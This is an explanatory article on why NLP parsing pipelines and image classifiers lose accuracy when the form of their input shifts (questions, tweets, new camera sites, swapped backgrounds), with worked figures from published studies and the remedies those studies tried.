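# Why language pipelines and image networks break when the form of their input changes

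## Changes in input form, and how they differ from overfitting

A machine-learning system learns from examples. Developers collect a training set, for instance photographs labelled with the animal in each, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. People then use the system on their own input, which often has familiar content in an unfamiliar form, such as a question where the training text had statements, or a known animal in a place where no training photograph showed it. Accuracy can then fall steeply, even in a system that scored well on its developers' tests. A system with this fault is brittle. Overfitting is a different fault, and a system can be brittle without it.

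A parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, such as which word is the main verb and which noun is its subject. Parsers trained on few questions can be much less accurate on them. Petrov, Chang and colleagues (2010), in *Uptraining for Accurate Deterministic Question Parsing*, trained parsers on 39,832 sentences from Wall Street Journal articles, only 334 of which were questions. On other Journal sentences, their own parser had a labelled attachment score (LAS) of 84.69%, meaning that it gave that share of words both the right grammatical head (the word that each one depends on) and the right relation to it. On questions, its score fell to 60.06%, although the questions averaged only nine words. Such errors also affect systems that rely on the parse. *Domain-Aware Dependency Parsing for Questions* describes a parse of "Will it rain tomorrow by noon?" that made "tomorrow"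 the direct object of "rain", which caused the system using the parse to miss the time in the question.

Image networks have a similar problem when a cow appears on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows photographs of cows with labels from ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. ClarifAI labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A few photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the paper also reports a large effect measured on thousands of wildlife images.

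### Form, content and covariate shift

The content of an input is whatever determines the right answer, and its form is how that content is presented, including wording, spelling, sentence structure, background, viewpoint and style. When the task is to name the animal in a picture, "cow" is the right answer whether or not the cow is on a beach, so the beach is part of the form. Training sets tend to hold idealised input that follows the conventions of the people who produced it. For example, newspaper editors correct the prose, and photographers prefer well-lit pictures with the subject in the centre, as Beery and colleagues point out.

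Statistics gives a more exact description. Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its right answer, and treat the training examples as random draws from a probability distribution $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$. The examples that turn up in use come from another distribution, $P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. When the two differ, there is a distribution shift. Examples from the training distribution are in-distribution, and the rest are out-of-distribution. Any such distribution factors into two parts:

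$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The first factor says how often each input occurs, and the second says which answer is right for a given input. In a covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable) the first factor changes and the second stays the same:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x)$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models trained on images and text together, applies the same definition to objects whose class occurs in the training data but whose appearance differs from the training images. A class that never occurred in training is a separate problem, which the benchmark calls semantic shift.

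Covariate shift requires $P(y \mid x)$ to stay fixed because adapting could otherwise be impossible. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of every cat becoming a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat", while the pictures stay the same. No classifier could adapt to this change, because nothing in the pictures would reveal it. Even when $P(y \mid x)$ is fixed, the problem isn't easy, because a model may never have learned the rule for the inputs it now receives.

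A standard correction multiplies the weight of each training example by $\beta(x) = P_{\text{use}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that training concentrates on the kind of input the system will receive in use. Suppose that users send the Wall Street Journal parser only questions, and that those questions resemble the 334 in its training set. Each of the 334 then gets a weight of about 119 (39,832 divided by 334) and every statement gets a weight of zero, so the parser must learn the grammar of English questions from 334 sentences. If an input had no chance of occurring in training, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

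Some shifts do little harm. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled ten datasets with realistic shifts, such as tumour slides from a new hospital and satellite images from later years. Models trained with standard methods performed substantially worse out of distribution on all ten, but the researchers had chosen these datasets partly because performance dropped on them. They also list real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including some between product categories when models classified the sentiment of reviews. They accept that no model can generalise to arbitrary shifts. A shift is a reason to measure accuracy again, because the size of the loss depends on the model and the shift.

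$P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed only if $x$ is the whole input. Petrov and colleagues suggest that similar runs of words appear in statements and in questions but need very different grammatical analyses. The full sentence still determines the right analysis, but for a parser that decides from a few neighbouring words, the rule has in effect changed, because the same clue now goes with a different right answer.

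### Three kinds of system

The traditional approach to text is the natural language processing (NLP) pipeline, a chain of separate programs. A tokeniser splits the text into words, a part-of-speech tagger marks each word as a noun, verb and so on, a parser builds the grammatical structure, and an extractor pulls out facts such as who bought what. Each program works on the output of the one before, so the parser uses a wrong tag as if it were correct. The parser of Petrov and colleagues depended on a separate tagger in this way, and they trained both programs on the same articles, which lacked questions.

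A neural image classifier takes a photograph as a grid of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic whose weights come from training, and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list. Unlike a language pipeline, it has no separately programmed stages, such as one that finds the animal and another that names it. Any pattern in the pixels that helps to predict the label can contribute to the score, including grass if most of the cows in the training set stand on it.

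Large language models are first trained on a more general task, predicting the next word or a missing one across a large body of text. Developers of chat systems usually train them further on human judgements of their replies, and users can then pose almost any task in plain words. A shift is harder to establish with these models because an outsider cannot compare $P_{\text{use}}$ with $P_{\text{train}}$ when the developer keeps the training text private. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, uses the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without checking it.

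### Three parts of an error

Overfitting means fitting chance patterns in the training sample, so that accuracy falls on new examples from the same distribution. Large neural networks have ample capacity to do this. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that they can fit even labels assigned at random to a large set of examples. Such a network would do no better than chance on new examples, because random labels contain nothing that carries over. To catch overfitting, developers measure the error on a held-out test set, which consists of examples from the training distribution that they kept out of training.

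Now take three error rates for one model: $E_{\text{train}}$ on its training examples, $E_{\text{held}}$ on the held-out test set, and $E_{\text{shift}}$ on data from a shifted distribution. Then

$$E_{\text{shift}} = E_{\text{train}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{held}} - E_{\text{train}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{shift}} - E_{\text{held}})}_{\text{brittleness}}$$

The equation holds for any three numbers because the added and subtracted terms cancel. It explains nothing by itself, but it shows which measurement is relevant to which fault. The figures below are for two imaginary classifiers of animals, tested on photographs with new backgrounds.

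| Invented example | Training error | Overfitting | Brittleness | Error on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle classifier | 5% | 0 points | 40 points | 45% |
| Overfitted classifier | 0% | 30 points | 2 points | 32% |

The brittle classifier gets 5% of its training photographs wrong, 5% of the held-out ones, and 45% of photographs with new backgrounds. The matching 5% rates show its developers that it generalizes to new photographs from the same source, but they don't reveal its failure on new backgrounds. A precaution that only shrinks the overfitting term cannot help here, because that term is already zero. Whether real precautions also affect the brittleness term is an empirical question. The overfitted classifier's problem, by contrast, shows up immediately on the held-out test set.

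Real measurements can show the same pattern. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Its error was 19.06% on images taken at the same places on different days, and 41.04% at places absent from the training set. Some mixture of training error and overfitting accounts for the first figure, and the brittleness term adds about 22 points to it. The problem has persisted since 2018. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a new detector for British mammals, warns that accuracy measured in-distribution still routinely drops when people first use such a model in a new setting.

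The brittleness term cannot separate unfamiliar input from input that is simply harder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, met this problem when they rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original recipe as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points. They split the drop into parts due to researchers having tuned their models on the old test set, the difference between the two distributions (which corresponds to the brittleness term), and chance in drawing the new images. Chance accounted for only about one point either way with 10,000 images, and the evidence was against tuning. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models. The parser allows a better check. Adding 2,000 questions to its training data raised its LAS on questions from 60.06%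 to 78.27%, so most of the loss came from what it had not been trained on.

This section leaves out two related problems, adversarial examples and label shift. Adversarial examples are inputs that an opponent seeks out to make a model fail. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists them as a separate challenge from distribution shift. In label shift, the frequencies of the classes change but each class looks the same as before, as when flu becomes more common but causes the same symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses this kind of case as motivation.

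*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses "label shift" to mean a change in $P(y \mid x)$, which others call concept shift. Its example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Label shift in the usual sense probably does not explain the camera-trap result, because Beery and colleagues found similar overall proportions of species at the old and new places.

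### When a change of form changes the answer

Whether an edit changes form or content depends on the task, because an edit counts as meaning-preserving only if the correct answer stays the same. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words in a different order. If the task is to identify who was bitten, the reordering changes the answer, so by the definition above it changes the content. For a program that only has to decide whether a sentence mentions an animal, the same reordering changes only the form, because the answer is still yes.

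Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, scrambled sentences and checked whether language models' predictions stayed the same. They almost always did when the task was to judge whether a film review is positive. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, agreement between predictions for the original and scrambled versions fell to near chance on the sentences whose order carried the most information.

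In ordinary text, word order is rarely needed to tell who did what. As Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) observe in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, a reader given the words "chef", "onion" and "chopped" knows who did the chopping without seeing the order. Order becomes decisive for unlikely events. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) gives the example "the bone chewed the dog", which nobody could express without strict word order or some other grammatical marking. A model that ignored order would do well on most sentences and fail on the rare ones where it matters. Papadimitriou and colleagues looked inside two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, and found that the early layers mostly reflected what kind of noun each word was, while the later layers registered that the onion is the subject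 in "The onion chopped the chef".

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of changing a sentence's grammar and changing its meaning. The test used four variants of sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", two of which were used for the main comparison. "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the meaning and changes the grammar, and "The author saved the lawyer" does the opposite. In four language models, the internal representations of two sentences were more alike when the grammar matched than when the meaning did, whereas people gave more weight to who did what when judging similarity. Some components of the models did track the roles reliably. The experiment does not show that a current chat model would answer questions about who did what wrongly, because it measured internal representations, and all four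 models are small or old by present standards and had no training on human feedback.

The hard case also shows that covariate shift covers more than changes of form. If a test set is filled with sentences like "man bites dog", $P(x)$ changes but the rule linking each sentence to its meaning does not. This is a covariate shift, even though each swap has changed the answer. A model can therefore fail on shifted input by changing its answer when only the form has changed, or by keeping its answer when the content has changed. The second failure also occurs with images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that combine images and text, reports that swapping the colours of objects or moving an object across the scene should often change the answer to a question but frequently does not.

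Even the parser's questions change more than the form of its input. "What does the Peugeot company manufacture?" has a different grammatical tree from "The Peugeot company manufactures cars", and a parser has to output the whole tree. The question is therefore a covariate shift for the parser, because it is a new sentence under the same rules of English. A later program that extracts who makes what would need only the relation the two sentences share, in which "company" is the subject of "manufacture", so for that program the question is the same content in a new form.

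## Language pipelines trained on edited news text

For two decades researchers trained most English parsers on the same text, the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank. A treebank is a collection of sentences that human annotators have analyzed grammatically, and this part holds about 40,000 of them. Editors had already corrected the spelling and capitalized the names, and nearly all of the sentences were statements. Every stage of a pipeline trained on this text relies on these patterns.

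### One sentence through four programs

The sentence "The Peugeot company manufactures cars." enters the pipeline as a string of characters. The tokeniser splits it into five words and a full stop. It relies on spaces to separate words and on punctuation to show where a sentence ends, so it can run two sentences together if the writer leaves out full stops.

The tagger receives these six pieces and gives each word a part of speech: determiner, proper noun, noun, verb, noun. Many English words can have more than one tag. If a word occurred in the training text, the tagger can combine the tags the word had there with clues from the neighbouring words. For an unknown word, it can use only the context and the spelling, including word endings and capital letters.

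The parser receives the tagged words and links each one to its head. A shift-reduce parser, a fast and widely used kind, works from left to right and keeps a stack of words that still need linking. At each step it either shifts the next word onto the stack or links the top two words and drops the dependent one. Here it shifts "The", "Peugeot" and "company", then links "Peugeot" and "The" to "company". It shifts "manufactures" and links "company" to it as its subject, then shifts "cars" and links it to "manufactures" as its object. A classifier trained on the treebank chooses each step based on the nearby input and the links made so far, and the parser never revises an earlier step.

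The extractor receives the finished parse tree. It might have a rule that the subject of "manufacture" is a maker and the object is a product, and use it to extract the fact that the Peugeot company makes cars. The rule works only if the parser has labelled the subject and object correctly.

The tagger might mark "manufactures" as a plural noun, which it can be in other sentences. The parser would then have no verb to build the sentence around, so the extractor would find neither a maker nor a product.

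### Returning nothing or returning a mistake

Some parsers use a grammar that linguists wrote by hand. If no combination of its rules produces a sentence, the grammar rejects it, and the parser may return no analysis. *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) explains that adding constraints to a grammar makes its analyses more precise but also causes it to reject sentences that its users find acceptable.

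One remedy is to pass the sentences an ordinary parser rejects to a second parser. *A Robust Parser Based on Syntactic Information* describes one with error recovery, which continues from the partial phrases the first parser built. The recovered analyses were rough, and in a test on 410 *Journal* sentences, only about 23% of the sentences got an analysis in which no phrase crossed the boundaries of a phrase in the correct tree.

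Statistical parsers learn from a treebank which structures are likely, and they output the best-scoring analysis even when every candidate is poor, so they rarely fail to return one. *Robustness Evaluation of Two CCG, a PCFG and a Link Grammar Parsers* (2008) accepts a failure to produce output only when the input is extremely distorted, and statistical parsers usually meet that standard. But a wrong tree has the same format as a right one, so the next program receives no sign of the mistake. Given "What are liver enzymes?", the parser of Petrov and colleagues labelled "What" as the subject, although the subject is "enzymes". A hand-written grammar that rejected the question would at least have made the problem visible.

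### Questions, where the structure changes

The shift-reduce parser's LAS fell from 84.69% on news to 60.06% on questions. Part of the loss began in the tagger, whose accuracy fell from 95.00% to 88.48%. One reason was unknown words, which made up 7.3% of the words in the questions and 3.4% in the news sentences. Some very common words were also used differently. "What" is a determiner in "what films", and it accounted for 81% of the determiners of this type in the questions, while "which" and "that" accounted for over 99% of them in the *Journal* text. The tagger's most common error was to mark such a determiner as a pronoun. It did so in "What films featured the character Popeye Doyle?", and the parser then built a wrong tree.

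To separate the tagger's errors from the parser's, Petrov and colleagues reran the parser with correct tags from human annotators. LAS rose to 88.53% on news and 68.92% on questions. The drop from news to questions shrank from 24.6 points to 19.6, so about 80% of it remained.

Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from sentence structure. In a statement, the noun before the verb is usually the subject, so the parser labelled "people" as a subject in "How many people did Randy Craft kill?", when it is the object of "kill". The parser had particular trouble with the relation that links "what" to the verb in "What is the oldest profession?", where its F-score was 8.64%. An F-score combines the share of a parser's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. This relation made up 0.5% of the links in the *Journal* training text and 6.0% in a sample of questions.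 The parser did well where questions and statements share the same structure, getting 98.86% of determiners right, such as the "the" in "the character".

Other parsers lost less accuracy. The best known is a latent-variable parser, which builds a tree of nested phrases. During training it divides each grammatical category, such as "noun phrase", into subtypes that no human has defined. Its LAS fell 11.4 points, from 90.48% on news to 79.10% on questions. Petrov and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a phrase grammar constrains the whole sentence, for instance by requiring a verb, whereas a shift-reduce parser makes a series of local decisions. The other is that some of the subtypes had come to represent the few questions in the training set.

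They tested the second explanation by removing all the questions, which made up fewer than 1% of the sentences, from the training set. The latent-variable parser's F-score on phrases in questions fell from 85.52% to 52.40%. A rival parser that had scored lower before now scored higher, at 56.39%. The latent-variable parser was good at learning from a few examples, but it had no special ability to handle a form that was missing from its training text.

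Developers still had a reason to prefer the weaker shift-reduce parser, because its running time grows in proportion to sentence length, while the latent-variable parser's grows with the cube of the length. Doubling the length of a sentence roughly doubles the shift-reduce parser's running time but multiplies the latent-variable parser's by about eight, which matters to anyone who wants to parse the web.

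### Tweets, where the words change too

Foster, Çetinoğlu and colleagues, in *#hardtoparse* (2011), tested a similar pipeline on sentences from Twitter. They used MaltParser, a shift-reduce parser, and a separate tagger, both trained on the *Journal*. Tagging accuracy fell from 96.3% on *Journal* sentences to 84.1% on 269 sentences from tweets, and LAS fell from 87.98% to 67.33%.

One of the tweets was "i heart beltran", in which "heart" is a verb meaning "love" and Beltran is a name. Tokenising it is easy because spaces separate the words. The tagger, however, marked "i" as a foreign word and both "heart" and "beltran" as ordinary nouns. With no word tagged as a verb, the parser treated the whole tweet as a noun phrase with "beltran" as the head and the other two words as its modifiers, as if "i heart" described a kind of beltran. An extractor looking for who loves whom would extract nothing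 from this tree because it contains no verb.

The training text plausibly explains each wrong tag. *Journal* editors capitalize "I" and "Beltran", and financial news rarely uses "heart" as a verb. The tagger made similar errors on other tweets, marking "LOL" as a proper noun, "twas" as a plural noun, and "Bed" in "Bed soon." as a past participle. Its training text lacked 16.6% of the words in the tweets, compared with 2.8% of those in the *Journal* sentences, and these unknown words accounted for 53% of its mistakes.

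The experiment itself caused a few of the tagger's errors. Foster and colleagues had replaced every user name with the word "Username" and every link with "Urlname", and the tagger mislabelled 22 of these 80 placeholders. Those 22 mistakes were only about one in twenty of its errors on the tweets. The researchers also split the tweets into sentences by hand, so the figures leave out any mistakes a program would have made at that step.

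With perfect tags, LAS was 89.95% on news and 78.32% on tweets. The drop was 11.6 points instead of 20.7, so 56% of the loss remained, compared with 80% for questions. Two other papers allow the same calculation for other kinds of text. *From News to Comment* (Foster, Çetinoğlu and colleagues, 2011) tested MaltParser on posts from a football forum. *Exploring Difficulties in Parsing Imperatives and Questions* (Hara, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2011) tested it on commands and questions from fiction and other literary prose.

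| New form | LAS from news to new form, tagger's own tags | LAS from news to new form, perfect tags | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-style questions | 84.69 to 60.06 | 88.53 to 68.92 | 80% |
| Questions in literary prose | 87.46 to 71.12 | 88.99 to 75.25 | 84% |
| Commands in literary prose | 87.46 to 73.37 | 88.99 to 77.57 | 81% |
| Forum posts | 88.0 to 76.1 | 90.0 to 80.4 | 81% |
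| Tweets | 87.98 to 67.33 | 89.95 to 78.32 | 56% |

The forum posts had about as many unknown words as the search-style questions (6.8%), and correct tags helped about as little. Unknown words were more than twice as common in tweets, where tagging errors caused nearly half of the loss. Pipelines fail on questions and commands mainly because of sentence structure, but on tweets the words themselves are also a major cause.

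The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different taggers and different ways of labelling the links. The choice of labels can greatly affect the score. When Hara and colleagues ran MaltParser on the question collection that Petrov and colleagues had used, LAS was 58.75%, and perfect tags raised it only to 60.42%. The collection lacks some annotation that Hara and colleagues' conversion to dependency trees normally uses, so part of the low score may come from mismatched labels rather than the parser.

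### How tagging errors add up

An accuracy of 84.1% may sound tolerable, but the parser works on whole sentences. Suppose that the tagger's errors are independent, so that each word has the same chance of a correct tag whatever happens to the others. The chance that a ten-word sentence has no tagging error is then

$$0.963^{10} \approx 0.69 \ \text{(news)}, \qquad 0.841^{10} \approx 0.18 \ \text{(tweets)}$$

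If tagging errors were independent, a 12-point fall in per-word accuracy would cut the share of sentences tagged without error from about 69% to about 18%. Real errors probably cluster in tweets full of slang rather than plainly written ones, so the true share of tweets tagged without error is likely to be higher than 18%.

However, one wrong tag seldom ruins a whole tree. By the same formula, only about 40% of 24-word news sentences would have perfect tags, yet the parser links about 88% of words in news correctly. In the published scores for tweets, the tagger got 15.9% of the words wrong, and these errors lowered LAS by 11.0 points, or roughly 0.7 of a correct link lost for each wrong tag. The same division for questions gives about 0.8.

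Errors compound again at the extractor, which needs at least two correct links to report who did what to whom. On tweets, MaltParser's F-score was about 68% for subjects and 65% for objects. If these scores were independent probabilities of getting each link right, the parser would get both right about 44% of the time.

### Retraining on automatic parses

Annotating sentences by hand is slow and expensive, so Petrov and colleagues used the accurate but slow latent-variable parser to produce training data for the fast shift-reduce parser, a method they call uptraining. From a large sample of search queries, they kept those of at most 160 characters that began with a word such as "what", "how" or "can". They parsed these questions with the latent-variable parser, converted the trees into dependency links, added the results to the *Journal* sentences, and retrained both the shift-reduce parser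 and the tagger.

LAS on questions rose from 60.06% to 76.94%, almost as high as with 2,000 hand-parsed questions. Training on both hand-parsed and machine-parsed questions raised it to 84.14%, almost the same as the parser's score on news. Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 questions. The analyses had to come from a better parser, since training the parser on its own analyses of the questions raised LAS only to 61.63%.

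They also replaced the tagger's output with word clusters that an algorithm had built from unlabelled text. The retrained parser's LAS was 83.73% with clusters, compared with 84.05% with tags. Once it had enough questions to learn from, the parser lost little accuracy without the tagger, which had introduced many of the early errors.

But uptraining requires developers to know in advance which new form their users will send, and to have a large supply of it. The developers here chose their training questions by the first word, so a question like "Peugeot makes which cars?" would have been excluded. Uptraining also requires a teacher that can already handle the new form reasonably well. The latent-variable parser could do this largely because its *Journal* training text included 334 questions. It would probably have been a poor teacher for a form that never appeared there.

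Retraining gives weaker results when the new form is more varied. Hara and colleagues retrained MaltParser and the tagger on hand-parsed examples of each form. LAS reached 92.55% on the search-style questions but only about 80% on the questions and commands from literary prose. They had fewer training examples for the literary sentences, which may explain some of the difference. But the search-style collection is also unusually uniform, with few yes/no questions and few that end in a tag such as "isn't it?". Some simple errors remained after retraining. In "Charge something for it", the tagger marked "Charge" as a noun, because *Journal* sentences tend to begin with a noun phrase.

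On tweets, uptraining raised the labeled attachment score (LAS) from 67.33% to 71.94%. After uptraining, the tagger marked "i" in "i heart beltran" as a pronoun, and the parser parsed the sentence correctly. In *From News to Comment*, parsers retrained on forum posts also did well on tweets, but those retrained on tweets did not do well on forum posts. Foster and colleagues caution that social media is not really a single kind of text, because its writers come from many places and backgrounds.

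*Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) describes a way to improve a parser on new text without using any examples of that text. The parser was trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. Its F-score for phrases was 89.7% on the *Journal* and 82.9% on the Brown corpus, whose parsed sections are mostly fiction. Adding a reranker, a second program that chooses among the parser's 50 best trees, raised the Brown score to 85.2%. The researchers then used the parser and reranker together to analyse 2.5 million sentences from the *Los Angeles Times*, and retrained the parser on the results. This raised the score to 87.8%, just below the 88.4% of a system trained on Brown itself.

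So more newspaper text can help a parser with fiction. It helped much less with telephone conversations, where the same two steps raised the F-score from 74.0% to 77.0%, still far below the score on news. General improvement seems to be enough when the new form is fairly close to the old one, but developers need more examples of the new form the more it differs.

### Web text and current parsers

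*Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web* (Petrov and McDonald) describes a competition Google organised to build one parser that would work across the web. Teams from 11 institutions received parsed *Wall Street Journal* sentences for training, along with a large amount of unparsed web text. A baseline parser trained only on the *Journal* had a labelled attachment score (LAS) of 89.37% on news and averaged 78.77% on three kinds of web text (answers to users' questions, newsgroup posts and business reviews). The best entry on web text averaged 83.46% but came seventh on news, so the ranking on edited text did not reliably predict the ranking on the web.

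The top five entries all combined several parsers or models. Petrov and McDonald could not tell whether such combinations are especially good at parsing unfamiliar text or are better at parsing all text. They doubted that hand annotation alone could solve the problem, because the web has too many kinds of text and new ones keep appearing.

Parsers have improved greatly since then, and most now use neural networks, but those trained on news still lose accuracy on informal text. In *Challenges to Open-Domain Constituency Parsing*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2022) found that parsers built on BERT had F-scores of almost 96% on news but only about 84% to 87% on product reviews, dialogue and forum posts. They scored about 92% on legal text, which is carefully edited. Scores across the different kinds of text correlated more closely with differences in grammatical structure than with the share of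 unknown words. Large language models have shown the same weakness. In *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025), every system tested parsed a sample of 1,000 sentences from dialogue, forums, law, literature and reviews much less accurately than standard test sets.

*Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (Mikulová, Štěpánková and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the training text still matters for Czech. It compares a parser trained only on newspaper and journal text with the same parser trained on a larger collection that added translated business news, speech and text written by internet users. The news-trained version had an LAS of 94.89% on news, 91.54% on speech and 82.74% on the users' text. Its basic part-of-speech tags were about 99% correct on all three, so the 12-point loss on users' text did not come mainly from confusing nouns with verbs, as it often did with tweets in 2011. The finer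 tags, which also record details such as grammatical case, were somewhat less accurate on that text.

Training on the full collection raised LAS to 89.84% on the users' text and 94.33% on speech. The score on news barely changed, from 94.89% to 95.04%, even though the collection was more than twice as large, which suggests that the parser benefited from the collection's variety and not just its size. Even then, LAS on the users' text remained about five points below LAS on news.

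Broader training text does not cover every form either. Padovani, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CAIT*, tested Stanza, a widely used set of language tools, on transcribed conversations between children and adults. Its standard English parser, whose training text already included web pages and Reddit posts, had a labeled attachment score (LAS) of 85.19%. A Stanza parser trained on such conversations reached 90.34%, and the best parser in the study, which had a different design, reached 92.51%.

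Some of the standard parser's errors resemble the ones on tweets 15 years earlier. Children often list words with nothing between them, as in "purple blue green". The standard parser usually made the last word the head and attached the others to it as modifiers, as MaltParser had done with "i heart beltran". The best retrained parser correctly analysed these as lists.

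## Image classifiers when background, viewpoint or style changes

Researchers test image classifiers by changing one property of the pictures at a time, such as the background or the camera angle, and measuring how far accuracy falls. They can't count the mistakes of each component separately, as they did with language pipelines, because an image classifier has no tagger or parser. Most of the networks below learned from ImageNet, whose standard training set has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They date from 2012 to 2019, and later models such as CLIP, which learned from web images and their captions, do better on several of the same tests.

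### From pixels to a label

A convolutional neural network, the usual kind of image classifier in those years, receives a colour photograph as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. It processes these numbers with filters, which are small grids of weights, for example three pixels by three. The network slides each filter across the picture, and at each position it multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the results. The sum is large where the picture resembles the filter's pattern, such as a dark area meeting a light one.

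The first layer has dozens of filters and produces a map for each, showing where that filter's pattern occurs. The second layer applies its own filters to these maps, so it can detect combinations of edges, such as corners. Between layers the network sets negative values to zero, because otherwise the stack would be equivalent to a single layer. It also shrinks the maps, so each position in a late layer depends on a large part of the picture.

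In ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, the last maps usually have 7 by 7 positions. Write $f_k(p)$ for the value of map $k$ at position $p$, and $w_{ck}$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. The network averages each map over its 49 positions and takes a weighted sum, which gives the class a score (leaving out a constant):

$$s_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_p f_k(p)\right) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_p \left(\sum_k w_{ck} f_k(p)\right)$$

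The right-hand side rearranges the sum to show that the score is an average of 49 local scores. If a cow covers 10 of the positions, grass and sky fill the other 39, and the formula doesn't mark which positions belong to the cow. Older networks such as AlexNet use further layers of weights instead of the average, but they don't mark the object either.

The scores then become confidences that add up to one:

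$$P(c) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Like a statistical parser, the network therefore always has an answer, even for a picture unlike anything in its training set.

Training does not separate the object from its surroundings either, because each photograph comes with one label for the whole picture.

### Backgrounds at new camera sites

A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes between pictures. Beery and colleagues used this to test classifiers on new backgrounds. They used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest, a region small enough to have the same species throughout. The training images came from even-numbered days at ten of the sites. One test set came from odd-numbered days at the same ten sites, and another from nine new sites. Although the classifier was pretrained on ImageNet, its error was more than twice as high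 at the new sites as at the original ten, the 22-point rise described earlier.

They then cropped every picture to a rectangle around the animal and trained another classifier on the crops. Its error was 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. Removing most of the background roughly halved the gap, from 22.0 points to 11.4, but the error at new sites was still more than twice the error at familiar ones.

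Neither number measures the effect of background alone. Cropping also enlarges distant animals, which makes them easier to recognise whatever the background. The sites differ in lighting as well as scenery, since some cameras use infrared and others a white flash. The experiment shows that moving to a new site causes many errors and background is probably a large part of the reason.

Adding more training images from the same sites did little to improve accuracy on crops from new sites, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimate that a species needs about 500 training examples to reach a certain error rate at familiar sites and about 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones. The estimate is rough because it comes from straight lines that fit the data loosely.

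Models transferred to new sites better when they had to find an animal than when they had to name it. Detectors, which only had to draw a box around the animal, scored about 77 out of 100 on single images from familiar sites and 71 on images from new sites. When they could use the most confident result from a short burst of images, they scored about 85 on both. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) builds on this difference with a system that runs a general animal detector first, and then a classifier trained on a small set of labelled images from the new region.

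### Objects pasted onto other backgrounds

To isolate the effect of the background, researchers can keep the object and replace everything around it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per class. They used a program called GrabCut to cut out each object, then pasted it onto a background from another photograph. In one version, the background came from a photograph of the same class, so an insect might move from one leaf to another. In a second version, it came from a random class, so the insect might end up on a road.

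A ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs classified 85.95% of the original test pictures correctly, but only 53.58% of those with random backgrounds. It would be wrong to blame the whole drop of 32.37 points on background. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old surroundings, and a network that has never seen such flaws may fail because of them. The pictures with same-class backgrounds have these flaws too, but their backgrounds still point to the right label. Accuracy on them was 73.80%, which splits the drop in two:

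$$\underbrace{85.95 - 53.58}_{32.37} = \underbrace{(85.95 - 73.80)}_{12.15,\ \text{pasting}} + \underbrace{(73.80 - 53.58)}_{20.22,\ \text{background}}$$

Xiao and colleagues recommend the second difference as the measure. It isolates the effect of information in the background if pasting lowers accuracy equally in both versions, which is plausible because the same program cut out the objects for both. Without this control, the effect of background would have looked about 60% larger.

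| ResNet-50 trained on | Original photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 85.95% | 73.80% | 53.58% | 40.54% |
| Objects on same-class backgrounds | 75.01% | 74.40% | 51.36% | 41.58% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 73.23% | 71.33% | 71.53% | 14.62% |

For the last column, the researchers covered the object with strips of background from the same image. The network in the first row still classified 40.54% of these images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of this accuracy came from the size of the covered area, which gives a clue to the size of the object. A network trained only on objects against black, which couldn't have learned anything about scenery, scored about 23% on such images.

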